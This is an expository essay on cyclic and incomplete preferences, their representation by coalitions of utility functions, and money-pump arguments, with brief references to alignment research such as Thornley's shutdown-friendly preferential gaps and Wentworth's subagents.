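This agent has no maximal lottery, because for every lottery there is another that it prefers. Any lottery p gives some outcome a positive probability. If that outcome is a, we can replace the chance of a with an equal chance of c and leave the rest of p unchanged. The agent prefers c to a, so by independence it prefers the new lottery to p. In the same way, we can replace b with a, or c with b. The same argument applies to any agent that satisfies independence and, for every outcome, prefers some other outcome, whether or not its preferences come from voting.

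An SSB agent with strengths of 1, 1 and 1 has the same preferences between a, b and c, and its maximal lottery m gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. For the majority-vote agent, m has an expected utility of 1 under all three functions. The lottery with 30% a, 50% b and 20% c has expected utilities of 1.1, 1.2 and 0.7, so the agent prefers it to m by two votes to one. By symmetry, it also prefers the lottery with 20% a, 30% b and 50% c, and the one with 50% a, 20% b and 30% c. An equal mixture of these three lotteries is m itself, so the agent violates convexity, and Sonnenschein's theorem on maximal elements therefore doesn't apply to it.

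### Coalitions of utility functions

We can also describe the majority vote by listing the winning pairs: {u₁, u₂}, {u₁, u₃} and {u₂, u₃}. The agent considers p at least as good as q when both functions in at least one pair rank p at least as high as q. We call these sets *coalitions*, and the whole family a coalitional multi-utility representation. In general, there can be any number of coalitions, of any size.

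*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with moods in place of votes. A shopper buys vegetables, chocolate and meat, and has a stoic, a hedonistic and a flexible mood. Each mood is a coalition of two or three utility functions that weigh the foods differently. She prefers 21 units of vegetables to 10 each of vegetables and chocolate, that basket to 10.8 each of chocolate and meat, and this last basket to the 21 units of vegetables, so her preferences form a cycle. She also can't compare 14 units of vegetables and 7 of meat with the basket of vegetables and chocolate, because the utility functions within each mood disagree about which is better.

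The first general theorem comes from Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*. It covers every reflexive relation on a metric space, which is a set of options with distances between them. Reflexive means that every option is at least as good as itself, and any representation by utilities requires this, because u(p) ≥ u(p) always holds. For each such relation, there is a family of sets U of continuous utility functions such that

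p ≿ q if and only if sup inf [u(p) − u(q)] ≥ 0,

where the infimum runs over the functions u in one set U and the supremum over all the sets in the family. (With finitely many functions, these are just the minimum and the maximum.) For the majority-vote agent's choice between a and b, the differences u(a) − u(b) are 1, −2 and 1. The minimum is −2 in both coalitions that contain u₂, and 1 in {u₁, u₃}. The maximum of these is 1, so the agent prefers a.

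The lotteries over a finite set of outcomes form a metric space, so the theorem applies to them. The functions assign each lottery a number, which need not be an average over outcomes. A single curve can therefore represent both preferences of niplav's two-outcome agent, as long as it is higher at a 75% chance of outcome *a* than at 25%, and higher at 30% than at 70%.

A short argument shows why such a family always exists:

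1. For each pair of lotteries s and t with s ≿ t, form the coalition of all continuous functions for which u(s) ≥ u(t).
2. All of these functions rank s at least as high as t, so the family yields every preference in the relation.
3. The coalition doesn't agree on any other pair of different lotteries p and q. If q is not t, the coalition includes a function that is 1 at q, 0 at p and t, and never negative. If q is t, then p is not s, and the coalition includes a function that is 0 at p and 1 at both s and t. In both cases, that function ranks q above p. So the family yields no extra preferences.

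This construction uses one coalition for every ordered pair in the relation, and each coalition contains infinitely many functions, so it restates the list of pairs in a longer form. The theorem guarantees that utility functions can express any preference relation, but not that they can do so more briefly than the list.

Nishimura and Ok also prove a continuous version. If the relation is continuous and the space of options is compact, as it is for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the family and each of its sets can be chosen to be compact. Finitely many functions in finitely many coalitions then approximate the whole family to within any given tolerance. This fits the earlier result that there are no more closed relations than real numbers.

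### When independence holds

For preferences that satisfy independence, the functions can be ordinary utilities, which assign one number to each outcome. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) proved in *Coalitional Expected Multi‐Utility Theory* that every reflexive relation over lotteries that satisfies independence can be represented by coalitions of expected utilities, even if the relation is incomplete, cyclic and discontinuous.

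They use a mirror image of the rule above. A coalition *blocks* p in favour of q if all its functions rank q strictly above p, and the agent holds p at least as good as q unless some coalition blocks p:

p ≿ q if and only if every U in the family contains a function u with E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q).

Any preference that has a representation under one rule also has one under the other, though the coalitions may differ. For the majority-vote agent, the same three pairs work under both rules.

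The proof in the working paper by Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) starts from the observation that, under independence, the agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on the direction from one to the other, not on how far apart they are or where in the triangle they lie. Let p − q be the list of differences in probability, p(x) − q(x). Suppose p − q and r − s point in the same direction, so that p − q = λ(r − s) for some λ > 0, and suppose r ≿ s. Then mixing q and r with weights 1/(1+λ) and λ/(1+λ) gives the same lottery as mixing p and s with those weights. By independence, the mixture of q and r is at least as good as the mixture of q and s. So the mixture of p and s is at least as good as the mixture of q and s, and by independence again, p ≿ q.

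The coalitions follow from this:

1. For each pair r and s where r is *not* at least as good as s, form the coalition of all utility functions that give s a higher expected utility than r.
2. If p is not at least as good as q, the coalition formed from that pair blocks p.
3. If p ≿ q, no coalition blocks p. To show this for the coalition formed from r and s, we need a function that ranks s above r and p at least as high as q. The only obstacle would be that r − s is a positive multiple of p − q. But then r would be at least as good as s, which contradicts the first step.

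With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle, and a preference that satisfies independence depends only on the direction from one lottery to another. Each direction is better, worse, indifferent or incomparable. For an agent that maximises expected utility, half of the directions are better and the opposite half are worse. For the majority-vote agent, the directions form six sectors of 60 degrees each (if the triangle has equal sides), which alternate between better and worse, with indifference along the lines between them. Transitivity requires that two improvements in a row add up to an improvement. The majority-vote agent violates this, because shifting a 10% chance from a to c, then from c to b, and then from b to a is an improvement at each step but leads back to the original lottery.

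With two outcomes, lotteries can differ in only two directions, towards a or towards b, so an agent that satisfies independence can only prefer a, prefer b, be indifferent or have a gap. niplav's two-outcome agent and the 2–2–1 agent of SSB utility both violate independence, so representing them requires the more general functions of the first theorem.

Hara and colleagues assume that the outcomes form a separable metric space, so that continuity is defined for utility functions. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) proves the same result without this assumption, for any non-empty set of outcomes, as long as each lottery gives positive probability to only finitely many of them. The utility functions can even be 0 for all but finitely many outcomes, because comparing two such lotteries involves only finitely many outcomes.

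### Putting the other axioms back

Adding axioms to independence restricts the coalitions, and adding all of them reduces the representation to a single utility function. The table uses the blocking rule and assumes that the outcomes form a compact metric space, which is true of any finite set.

| Added to independence | Coalitions in the family |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No restriction |
| Completeness | Every two coalitions have a function in common |
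| Continuity | The family and its coalitions are compact |
| Completeness and continuity | Both of the above |
| Completeness, continuity, no strict cycles | Compact, and one function belongs to all coalitions |
| Completeness, continuity, transitive strict preference | There is only one coalition, and it is compact |
| Continuity and transitivity | Each coalition consists of one function |
| All three axioms | There is only one function |

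The condition for completeness prevents contradictory blocks. If one coalition blocks p in favour of q, all of its functions rank q higher. Every other coalition shares at least one of those functions, so none can block q in favour of p. In the majority-vote example, any two of the three pairs share a function, but no function belongs to all three, which makes a cycle possible.

If one function belongs to every coalition, no coalition can block the lottery that this function ranks highest, so the agent has a maximal lottery. The agent's strict preferences can't form a cycle either, because each would need a blocking coalition. The common function would then have to rank every lottery in the cycle above the next and the last above the first, which is impossible. Hara and colleagues prove the harder converse, that any complete and continuous preference without strict cycles has a family with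 such a common function.

When the agent has a single coalition, it holds p at least as good as q if even one function does, and strictly prefers p only if all of them do. Hara and colleagues compare this to what Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper called *justifiable preferences*, since the agent needs only one justification for a choice. They use it to answer a question about diversification. Suppose an investor has two utility functions and considers three assets whose payoffs depend on the same random draw (the dollar amounts here rescale their example):

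| Asset | Expected value under u | Expected value under v |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for certain | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5/8 chance of $4 | 0.45 | 2.50 |
| 3/8 chance of $8 | 0.38 | 3.00 |
| One third of the first, two thirds of the third | 0.42 | 2.33 |

The function v is the payoff in dollars, and u rises steeply up to $1 and more slowly after that. The two functions rank the first three assets in opposite orders, so the investor is indifferent between any two of them. A consistent risk-averse investor indifferent between all three would never rank a blend of them below any of the three. Yet both u and v rank the second asset above the blend of the first and third. Hara and colleagues report that they couldn't settle the diversification question without their representation theorems. The theorems are therefore useful for proving facts about whole classes of agents, even when nobody could write down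 the coalitions for a particular agent.

Hara and colleagues could not find a useful description of the coalitions for preferences that are transitive but discontinuous, and left this as an open problem. Melvin Hausner and James Wendel showed in 1952 that if such preferences are also complete, a series of utility functions can represent them instead, where each function only breaks the ties left by the earlier ones. The person who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar has preferences of this kind.

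### Unanimity and subagents

If every coalition in the table consists of one function, p is at least as good as q only when p scores at least as high as q on every function. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, when the outcomes form a compact metric space, this *unanimity* rule represents exactly the preferences that satisfy transitivity, continuity and independence, whether or not they are complete.

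Just two utility functions can represent the preferences of Aumann's cocoa drinker, which SSB utility cannot. Both functions assign 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other 0.6. A gamble that yields coffee with probability x, and otherwise tea, has an expected utility of 1 − x under both. When x is above 0.6, both functions rank cocoa above the gamble, and when x is below 0.4, both rank the gamble above cocoa. In between, the two functions rank them differently, so the drinker has no preference.

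In AI alignment research, John Wentworth has proposed modelling agents with incomplete preferences as committees of *subagents*, in which each subagent has its own utility function and can veto a change. Such a committee's preferences follow the unanimity rule. The word "subagent" suggests that the agent is internally made up of such parts, but the theorem doesn't require this.

Unanimity can't produce a cycle, because if every function ranks p at least as high as q and q at least as high as r, every function also ranks p at least as high as r. The majority-vote agent's utilities add up to 3 for each outcome, so the three expected utilities of any lottery also add up to 3. If one function ranks a lottery above another, some other function must therefore rank it below. Unanimity thus leaves any two different lotteries unranked, while majority voting with the same functions ranks all lotteries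 and produces a cycle. Coalitions include both rules as special cases.

An agent may also follow one rule when it is sure and another when it has to choose. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe an agent by two relations. The first contains only the comparisons that the agent finds easy, and is transitive but possibly incomplete. The second contains its choices from pairs, and is complete but possibly cyclic. They assume that if the agent chooses x over y, and easily judges y to be at least as good as z, it chooses x over z. They prove that a single set of transitive rankings accounts for both relations. The agent is sure when all the rankings agree, and may choose an option if at least one ranking supports it. The cocoa drinker would be sure about gambles with more than a 60% or less than a 40% chance of coffee, and could choose either drink in between.

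Under unanimity, an agent strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q if at least one function ranks p higher and none ranks it lower. The other functions may rank p and q equally. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) notes that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem typically yields some functions that have such ties. He characterises the preferences that a compact set of functions can represent when every function must rank p strictly higher than q whenever the agent strictly prefers p.

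Unanimity is also limited by the number of possible outcomes. Leonetti considers lotteries that each involve finitely many outcomes, and preferences that satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity based on sequences. A set of utility functions can always represent these preferences by unanimity if the set of possible outcomes is countable, but whenever it is uncountable, some of these preferences have no such representation. Coalitions can still represent them, since his theorem about coalitions holds for outcome sets of any size.

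### What the coalitions cost

The number of coalitions needed has no upper limit, even with three outcomes. Under the first rule, where one agreeing coalition is enough, the directions that a coalition favours form a single unbroken sector of the compass. The majority-vote agent has three separate sectors of better directions, so it needs three coalitions. Another agent could have 1,001 better sectors alternating with 1,001 worse ones. It would still satisfy completeness, continuity and independence, but would need at least 1,001 coalitions. If there are infinitely many separate better sectors, no finite family of coalitions is enough.

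For the same reason, an observer can't learn these preferences from a fixed number of choices. We can pick any number of directions on the compass, no two of them the same or opposite, and mark each as better or worse as we please. Some complete, continuous preference that satisfies independence will fit all the marks. The VC dimension of these preferences is therefore infinite, but it becomes finite if they must also satisfy transitivity.

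Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, object to Nishimura and Ok's representation on similar grounds, because a set of sets of functions requires so much information. They propose functions defined on only some of the options. The agent considers x at least as good as y if at least one function is defined on both and every such function ranks x at least as high as y. A cycle in which the agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a then needs three functions, each defined on two outcomes. That is simpler than three coalitions, but each function here records only one pairwise preference, so the advantage disappears when there are many unrelated preferences.

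Several families can also fit the same preference. We can add the average of u₁ and u₂ to the coalition {u₁, u₂} without changing the preference, because whenever both functions favour p, so does their average. The majority-vote agent then has four selves instead of three. We could also describe it as an agent with three moods that each apply two tests, and we couldn't tell from its preferences which description was right. Leonetti proves that the family is "essentially unique", but for comparisons between lotteries this means little more than that two families fit the same preference when they block the same comparisons. His result for unanimity is stronger. Two sets of functions represent the same preference only if adding all positive rescalings, constants, weighted averages and limits to each produces the same larger set.

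The selves therefore need not correspond to anything inside the agent. The proof by Hara and colleagues constructs them from the agent's preferences, so a lookup table that satisfied independence would have selves too. Aguiar and colleagues construct selves directly from data. They study consumers whose purchases may form cycles, provided that no two purchases contradict each other. One example is a shopper who buys three different baskets at three different sets of prices, spending 22 each time although the next basket in the cycle would have cost only 13. They prove that coalitions can explain any finite set of such purchases, using a separate utility function for each pair of purchases. A hundred purchases would give the shopper about 5,000 selves, which are not plausibly parts of her mind.

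When a committee's members actually vote, its coalitions describe how it decides, and we could check them by asking the members. To claim that an AI system or a person has three selves, we need evidence from inside the system, or at least successful predictions about new choices.

The theorems solve half of niplav's open problem, because they encode all inconsistent preferences over lotteries, at least when the relation is reflexive. They also meet his condition that consistent preferences should form a recognisable part of the set, because these are the preferences that need only one coalition with one expected-utility function. But they don't meet his condition that each preference should correspond to exactly one structure, unless we add a rule for choosing among the families that fit. They also don't make the structures small, and no theorem could do so for arbitrary preferences, because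 there are more of these than finite lists of real numbers.

Fixing the number of selves in advance gives a short description. With ten outcomes, a majority vote among three selves needs 24 utilities, eight for each self, compared with 44 numbers for an SSB function. A standard counting bound from learning theory puts the VC dimension for these three-self agents below 150, so about 3,000 comparisons are enough for ε and δ of 5%, up to a constant factor. Finding three utility functions that fit those comparisons may still take a lot of computation. When there are many outcomes, three selves can produce only a small fraction of the possible cycles. Modelling an agent this way therefore assumes that its inconsistency comes from a few conflicting criteria, which we can test on comparisons that we did not use to fit the model.

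## What does an agent with cyclic preferences do, and can it be exploited?

The 2–2–1 agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, so its preferences don't determine what it will choose from a menu of all three. The Maximization Rule, as Gustafsson calls it, permits an option only if the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it, so it permits none of the three. We need another rule to predict the agent's behaviour, and the prediction depends on which rule we add.

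### Four ways to choose

The simplest agent holds one option at a time and accepts any swap to something it prefers, without considering later offers. If it prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, it will swap a for c, c for b, and b for a, and repeat this cycle as long as someone offers the swaps. Its final option depends on which one it started with and when the offers stopped.

Another agent might choose from the smallest dominating group, which is the smallest group of options whose members it strictly prefers to everything outside. In a cycle of three, this group contains all three options, so the agent may take any of them. The rule excludes a fourth option d that is worse than all three, but it can permit choices that look foolish. For example, the menu might be a, b, c and a⁻, where a⁻ is a with one cent less. The agent prefers a to a⁻, but it also prefers a⁻ to b, because it prefers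 a to b by much more than a cent. The smallest dominating group is then the whole menu, so the agent may take a⁻ although a is available. Gustafsson's Uncovered-Choice Rule avoids this by excluding an option x if the agent prefers some option y to x, and also prefers y to everything to which it prefers x. Here the rule excludes a⁻, because of a, and permits a, b and c.

An agent that can randomise might choose its maximal lottery, if it has one. The probabilities in that lottery then predict how often the agent will take each option.

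Finally, an agent can work out where each sequence of choices would leave it, adopt one plan, and keep to it even when it would prefer to deviate. Philosophers call this resolute choice. The agent's cyclic preferences don't determine which plan to adopt, so it still needs a rule for choosing one.

The rules also differ when the options arrive one at a time. Suppose the agent holds a, and a trader offers to swap a for c, then c for b, then b for a, charging one cent per swap. If the agent refuses an offer, the trader leaves. In the table, an agent that uses the dominating group or the maximal lottery applies its rule once, to the four possible results, and then carries out its choice. The planner in the last row picks its plan with the Uncovered-Choice Rule.

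| Rule | Choice from a, b and c | Result of the three offers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any preferred swap | Depends on what it already holds | a, three cents poorer |
| Smallest dominating group | Any of the three | Any result, even a and three cents poorer |
| Maximal lottery | a 2/5, b 1/5, c 2/5 | Stops at a, b or c in almost these proportions |
| Keep to a plan | Any of the three | Stops at a, b or c as planned |

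### The money pump

The agent in the first row is caught in a money pump. It pays one cent to trade a for c, another to trade c for b, and a third to trade b for a, each time preferring what it gets to what it gives up. It now has a again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. In Gustafsson's version, a dean charges the candidate with three job offers $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate is back at the full professorship and $60 poorer.

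The trader could charge more than a cent. If the strength of each preference is the most the agent will pay for that trade, in dollars, he can get almost $1 for c, almost $2 for b and almost $2 for a, or nearly $5 per lap. Differences between HodgeRank's scores add up to zero around any loop, so all of this money comes from the cyclic part of the strengths, which the scores leave out.

A plan doesn't help an agent that is free to reconsider it. Suppose the agent uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule and plans to stop at b. After two swaps it holds b, and the trader offers a for one more cent. At the start, the rule excluded paying three cents to end up with a, because the agent could keep a for free. That option is gone, so the rule now permits the swap, and the agent prefers a to b.

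### Reasoning backwards

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can do better by starting from the last one, a method known as backward induction.

1. If it ever holds b, it will pay the third cent to get a.
2. So accepting b at the second offer really means ending up with a, three cents poorer. Refusing means keeping c, one cent poorer. It prefers c, so it will refuse.
3. So accepting c at the first offer means ending up with c, and refusing means keeping a. It prefers c, so it accepts.

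The agent makes one swap and stops. It has paid a cent for something it prefers to what it had, so the money pump has failed.

Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) explains how foresight stops the ordinary pump, then describes a pump that it can't stop. This second pump works because the trader, who makes three offers in total, repeats any offer the agent refuses. In a simplified version, the agent starts with a, and the trader offers c, then b, then a⁻, which is a minus a cent. Only the last of these swaps costs anything. The agent will accept the final offer whatever it is, because the trader always proposes something it prefers. If it refuses b at the second offer, he will offer b again and it will take it, so it does better to accept b at once and finish with a⁻. If it refuses c at the first offer, it will accept c and then b later, and finish with b. It prefers a⁻ to b, so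 it makes all three swaps and ends up with a again, minus a cent.

This reasoning relies on the agent predicting what it would do after refusing an offer, even though the same reasoning implies that refusing would be a mistake. Gustafsson shows that if the agent expects to choose badly after a mistake, refusing the first offer can be sensible, in which case the pump fails.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore designed a pump in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. The agent holds a, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

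1. Pay one cent and keep a.
2. Swap a for b.
3. Swap a for c.

At the third offer the agent would take c. The second offer is therefore a choice between b and c, and the agent would take b. So the first offer is a choice between a⁻ and b, and the agent pays the cent. It could have kept a for free by refusing all three offers, but it knows that it wouldn't, so in effect it pays to protect itself against its own later choices.

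Here the agent needs to trust itself to choose rationally only at offers it could reach without a mistake. Suppose that refusing the first and second offers are both rational. The agent would then still be rational at the third offer and would take c. But it could foresee this at the second offer, where it prefers b to c, so refusing the second offer is not rational. If refusing the first offer is rational, then, the agent would take b at the second. It could foresee this at the first offer, where it prefers a⁻ to b, so refusing the first offer is not rational either.

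The same design works for cycles of any length, and the loss can be as large as the trader likes. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a sequence of just over 100 million offers in which the price falls by a cent from each offer to the next, and the agent begins by paying $1,000,000.02 to keep a. With the 2–2–1 strengths, the trader could change the price in bigger steps and would need only about 600,000 offers. In both cases, the agent has to foresee a very long series of offers without noticing that anything is wrong with its preferences.

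Tom Dougherty proposed a money pump that doesn't need backward induction, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also discuss it. The agent starts with one unit each of a, b and c. The trader offers to swap a unit of a for one of c, a unit of c for one of b, and a unit of b for one of a, with a fee on the last swap. The agent prefers to accept each swap whatever it does about the others, but if it accepts all three, it ends up with its original bundle and less money. The pump works only if the options come in units, which three job offers don't, and if the agent's preference for another unit doesn't depend on how many it already has.

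### Lotteries don't remove the problem

A trader can get money from the 2–2–1 agent even when it holds its maximal lottery p\*, although it strictly prefers no other lottery to p\*. After the draw, the agent will have a, b or c, and will prefer one of the others. Suppose the trader announces that he will then offer it that preferred option for two cents. The agent knows that it would accept, so it now faces a 2/5 chance of c, a 1/5 chance of a and a 2/5 chance of b, less two cents. Because it is indifferent between p\* and any other lottery, it prefers p\* less one cent to this result. If the trader offers to leave for one cent, the agent pays him, although it could have kept p\* for free by refusing every offer.

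Gustafsson uses an even lottery over the three options in this way against agents that practise *self-regulation*. A self-regulating agent avoids, if it can, any step that might lead to a result it would not choose from a menu of all the results. In the three-offer pump, it refuses to pay for a, because it would never choose a⁻ when a was available. In the lottery version, paying the trader and refusing him both lead to results it would not have chosen, so self-regulation doesn't exclude either.

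Another money pump against foresighted agents, by John Cantwell, first has the agent choose one of three pairs: a⁻ or b, b⁻ or c, and c⁻ or a. Whichever pair it chooses, the agent then takes the option with the fee, though it could have had the same option for free by starting with a different pair. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't count this as exploitation, and cite Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016) on this point. The agent may end up with something it prefers to what it started with, and nobody has necessarily made a profit.

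To exploit an SSB agent, a trader needs only one later offer. The 2–2–1 agent prefers an even chance of b or c to an even chance of a or c by 1/4, although it prefers a to b. Suppose it holds the lottery over b and c, and the trader offers to swap b for a for free if b comes up. The agent would accept that swap, so its lottery has in effect become an even chance of a or c, which it likes less. It will therefore pay up to 25 cents to stop the trader from making the offer, even though it would accept the swap if b came up.

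This is Gustafsson's pump against violations of independence, and it doesn't require a cycle. The SSB agent that makes the Allais choices has transitive preferences, but it would pay in the same way to keep L4 if the trader threatened to offer it a safer prize halfway through the draw. The majority-vote agent satisfies independence and avoids this pump, though the three-offer pump still works against it.

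### What the pumps assume, and the resolute reply

Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. He also assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance, because losing money to a better-informed trader needn't show that anything is wrong with its preferences. Every strict preference must be strong enough that the agent would pay some small amount to act on it, or it could simply refuse to pay. Finally, he assumes that preferences are irrational if they lead to exploitation in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He doesn't claim that money pumps are common, or that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether vulnerability to a money pump shows irrationality at all.

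The most important assumption here is *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that what is rational now depends only on the choices still ahead, not on options the agent has already given up. A resolute agent violates this assumption. In the three-offer pump, it plans to refuse every offer and keep a, and it refuses c at the third offer even though it prefers c to a.

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as replies to his arguments. If the agent still prefers c at the third offer, he considers it irrational to refuse, because the trader is no longer asking for money and the reason for making the plan has gone. The agent then only has to choose between a and c. The agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants c. But then it has escaped by giving up the cycle, which supports the argument against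 cycles. It might also bind itself so that it can't deviate, but Gustafsson treats this as an option that the original problem didn't include and that a trader could make expensive.

A subtler reply is that the agent may care about how it got an option. It could prefer a to b, but prefer b to "a, after paying for something I could have had for free". Gustafsson answers that missed opportunities are sunk costs, and that caring about them for their own sake is irrational. The usual axioms don't rule this out, since they allow an agent to care about anything. But he needs some restriction like this, because any behaviour looks consistent if the outcomes are described finely enough.

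These objections are about what is rational, and they have less force against resolute choice as a prediction of what an agent will do. Plenty of people stick to a plan after they have stopped wanting to, and a program can do the same. Sticking to the plan also keeps the agent's cycle from showing in its behaviour. Someone who watched it refuse c while holding a would conclude that it preferred a to c, and it behaves in the three-offer pump as we would expect of an agent that ranked a first. The cycle might still show if the agent adopted a different plan the next day.

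Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, prove more generally that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be both invulnerable to money pumps and "maximally opportunist", their term for a further requirement on how an agent responds to its opportunities.

### Why gaps are easier to protect than cycles

An agent with incomplete preferences can also lose money to a trader, though its preferences never require it to. Suppose it holds a and can't compare b with either a or a⁻. A trader offers b for a, then a⁻ for b. The agent's preferences permit each swap, and if it accepts both, it has paid a cent for nothing. Gustafsson calls such a pump *non-forcing* and agrees that it makes a poor exploitation scheme, since the agent may just keep b.

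He therefore builds a stronger one. The agent holds a, and the trader again stops at the first offer it accepts:

1. Pay one cent and keep a.
2. Pay two cents and keep a.
3. Swap a for b.
4. Swap a for b less one cent.

The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with *b* minus one cent, and can't lead to anything it prefers to *b*, so a cautious agent accepts *b*. At the second offer, it can't compare *b* with *a* minus two cents, so it might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it two cents poorer, and again can't lead to anything it prefers, so it pays the one cent.

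The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that let people shut them down, proposes a policy that defeats this pump. The agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. If it has refused to pay one cent, it will not pay two, and if it has refused b, it will not take b less one cent. It ends up with a or b and has paid nothing.

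The policy also never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose the agent turned down x and now has to choose between y and z, and the policy rules out y because y is worse than x. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it prefers y to z. But then z is also worse than x, by transitivity. Since both options are worse than x, an agent with foresight would have taken x.

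Thornley's policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, and Gustafsson objects that an agent with a gap has no reason to stick to its plan once the options that justified it are gone. He may be right, but he can't object in this case that the agent is choosing against its own preferences. A harmless policy only has to exist to show that a capable agent with gaps can avoid losing money.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises this idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent picks a plan from those it now finds acceptable, choosing one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when chance events affect what it will face. The result holds for agents that reason backwards and for agents that re-plan at every step. Under uncertainty, the result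 for re-planners also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Critics worry that an agent following such a rule will gradually fill in its gaps and eventually act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule between hay and water. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will stop, but it could have gone to either at the start. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that they fill no gaps as long as no new options appear, and that otherwise there is a permanent limit on how many they can fill.

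Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that gaps are costly all the same. Wentworth had previously held that his committees of subagents can't be exploited, and this post retracts that claim. Two people share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

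John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and on 40 evenings they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. If John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/2, they will swap 20 mushroom pizzas for anchovy and, on average, 20 anchovy pizzas for pepperoni. The expected net result is 20 more pepperoni pizzas and 20 fewer mushroom ones, which both of them prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to complete them by contract or precommitment.

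Thornley replies that the vetoes cause the loss, because the pair votes on each swap in isolation. If they knew that they could later exchange anchovy for pepperoni, they could accept anchovy first and still keep their gaps. Wentworth answers that agents usually don't know which offers are coming. Thornley thinks they can work with probabilities instead. So they disagree largely about how far ahead the agent can see. Wentworth and Lorell list as a problem that their pair is short-sighted when trading but far-sighted when signing the contract. However, a designer who fixed the preferences in advance could supply the missing foresight.

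None of this carries over directly to cycles, because Thornley's proof relies on transitivity. In a cycle, his policy can leave an agent with no permitted option. Let the 2–2–1 agent start with a, and let the trader offer c, then b, then a, for one cent each, continuing even after a refusal. The agent pays a cent for c and so turns down a. The policy then rules out b, because b is worse than a, so the agent keeps c even though it prefers b. When the trader offers a for another cent, the policy forbids accepting, because the agent would have a but be two cents poorer than if it had kept a at the start. The policy also forbids keeping c, because the agent turned down b, which it prefers to c even after paying the extra cent.

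Petersen's results exclude cycles that contain a strict preference. The rule begins by eliminating every option that the agent likes less than some other option, which would eliminate a, b and c. The method that Wentworth and Lorell propose for filling gaps doesn't remove cycles either. It adds preferences where the agent has none, without contradicting existing ones. A cycle has no gap to fill, and turning it into a ranking means reversing at least one preference.

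An agent could, however, replace the preferences in its cycle with preferential gaps. Nishimura's transitive core drops all three preferences between a, b and c, but it keeps the preference for a over a⁻, because anything the agent prefers to a it also prefers to a⁻. If the agent adopted the core as its preferences, it could follow Thornley's policy without conflict, and no trader could money-pump it. But its preferences would then no longer be cyclic, much like those of the resolute agent that revises its preferences.

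### What a trader needs in practice

To run the basic pump, the trader has to know which way the cycle goes. The 2–2–1 agent will swap a for c but not a for b, so a trader who offers swaps in the wrong order sells nothing. He can find the direction by trial and error, since he loses only time when the agent refuses. But with ten options and no knowledge of the agent's preferences, he may have to try many of the 45 pairs. He also needs to have b and c in stock, and no competitor can be offering the same swaps for less. In the three-offer pump the agent pays in advance, so it must also believe that the later offers will come.

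The agent's choices needn't be perfectly reliable for a trader to exploit them. Tversky's participant, whose choices ran in a cycle through five lotteries, made each of the five choices in the cycle between 75% and 85% of the time. If that person had treated swaps the same way, deciding independently each time, a trader who repeated every refused offer would have needed about six offers on average to complete the cycle of five swaps. Tversky didn't charge for swaps, so we don't know whether a fee would have changed the choices.

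The loss matters because the trades repeat, but repetition also gives the agent a chance to notice the cycle, even without backward induction. An agent that remembers what it has held, and refuses to pay for anything it previously gave up, stops at b after two swaps and loses at most two fees. It then keeps b although it prefers a, which an agent has a reason to do only if it has been through the cycle or can foresee it.

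The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* asks why clear cases of money-pumping seem so rare. It suggests, among other things, that the conditions are too specific, that each swap earns too little, and that people recognise the trick and tell the trader to go away. These are guesses, but the arithmetic supports the one about earnings. At one cent per swap and one swap a minute, the trader makes 60 cents an hour. At close to the highest fees the 2–2–1 agent will accept, he makes almost $100 an hour, but the agent then loses nearly $5 every three minutes and ends up with the same item it started with.

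## What would cyclic preferences do to the coherence arguments about AI?

Coherence arguments try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave before anyone has built them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has since made the idea popular. It usually runs like this:

1. An agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
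2. An agent that violates an axiom will sometimes follow a *dominated strategy*. Compared with another strategy open to it, a dominated one leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
3. Training, competition or self-modification will remove dominated strategies from advanced AI systems.
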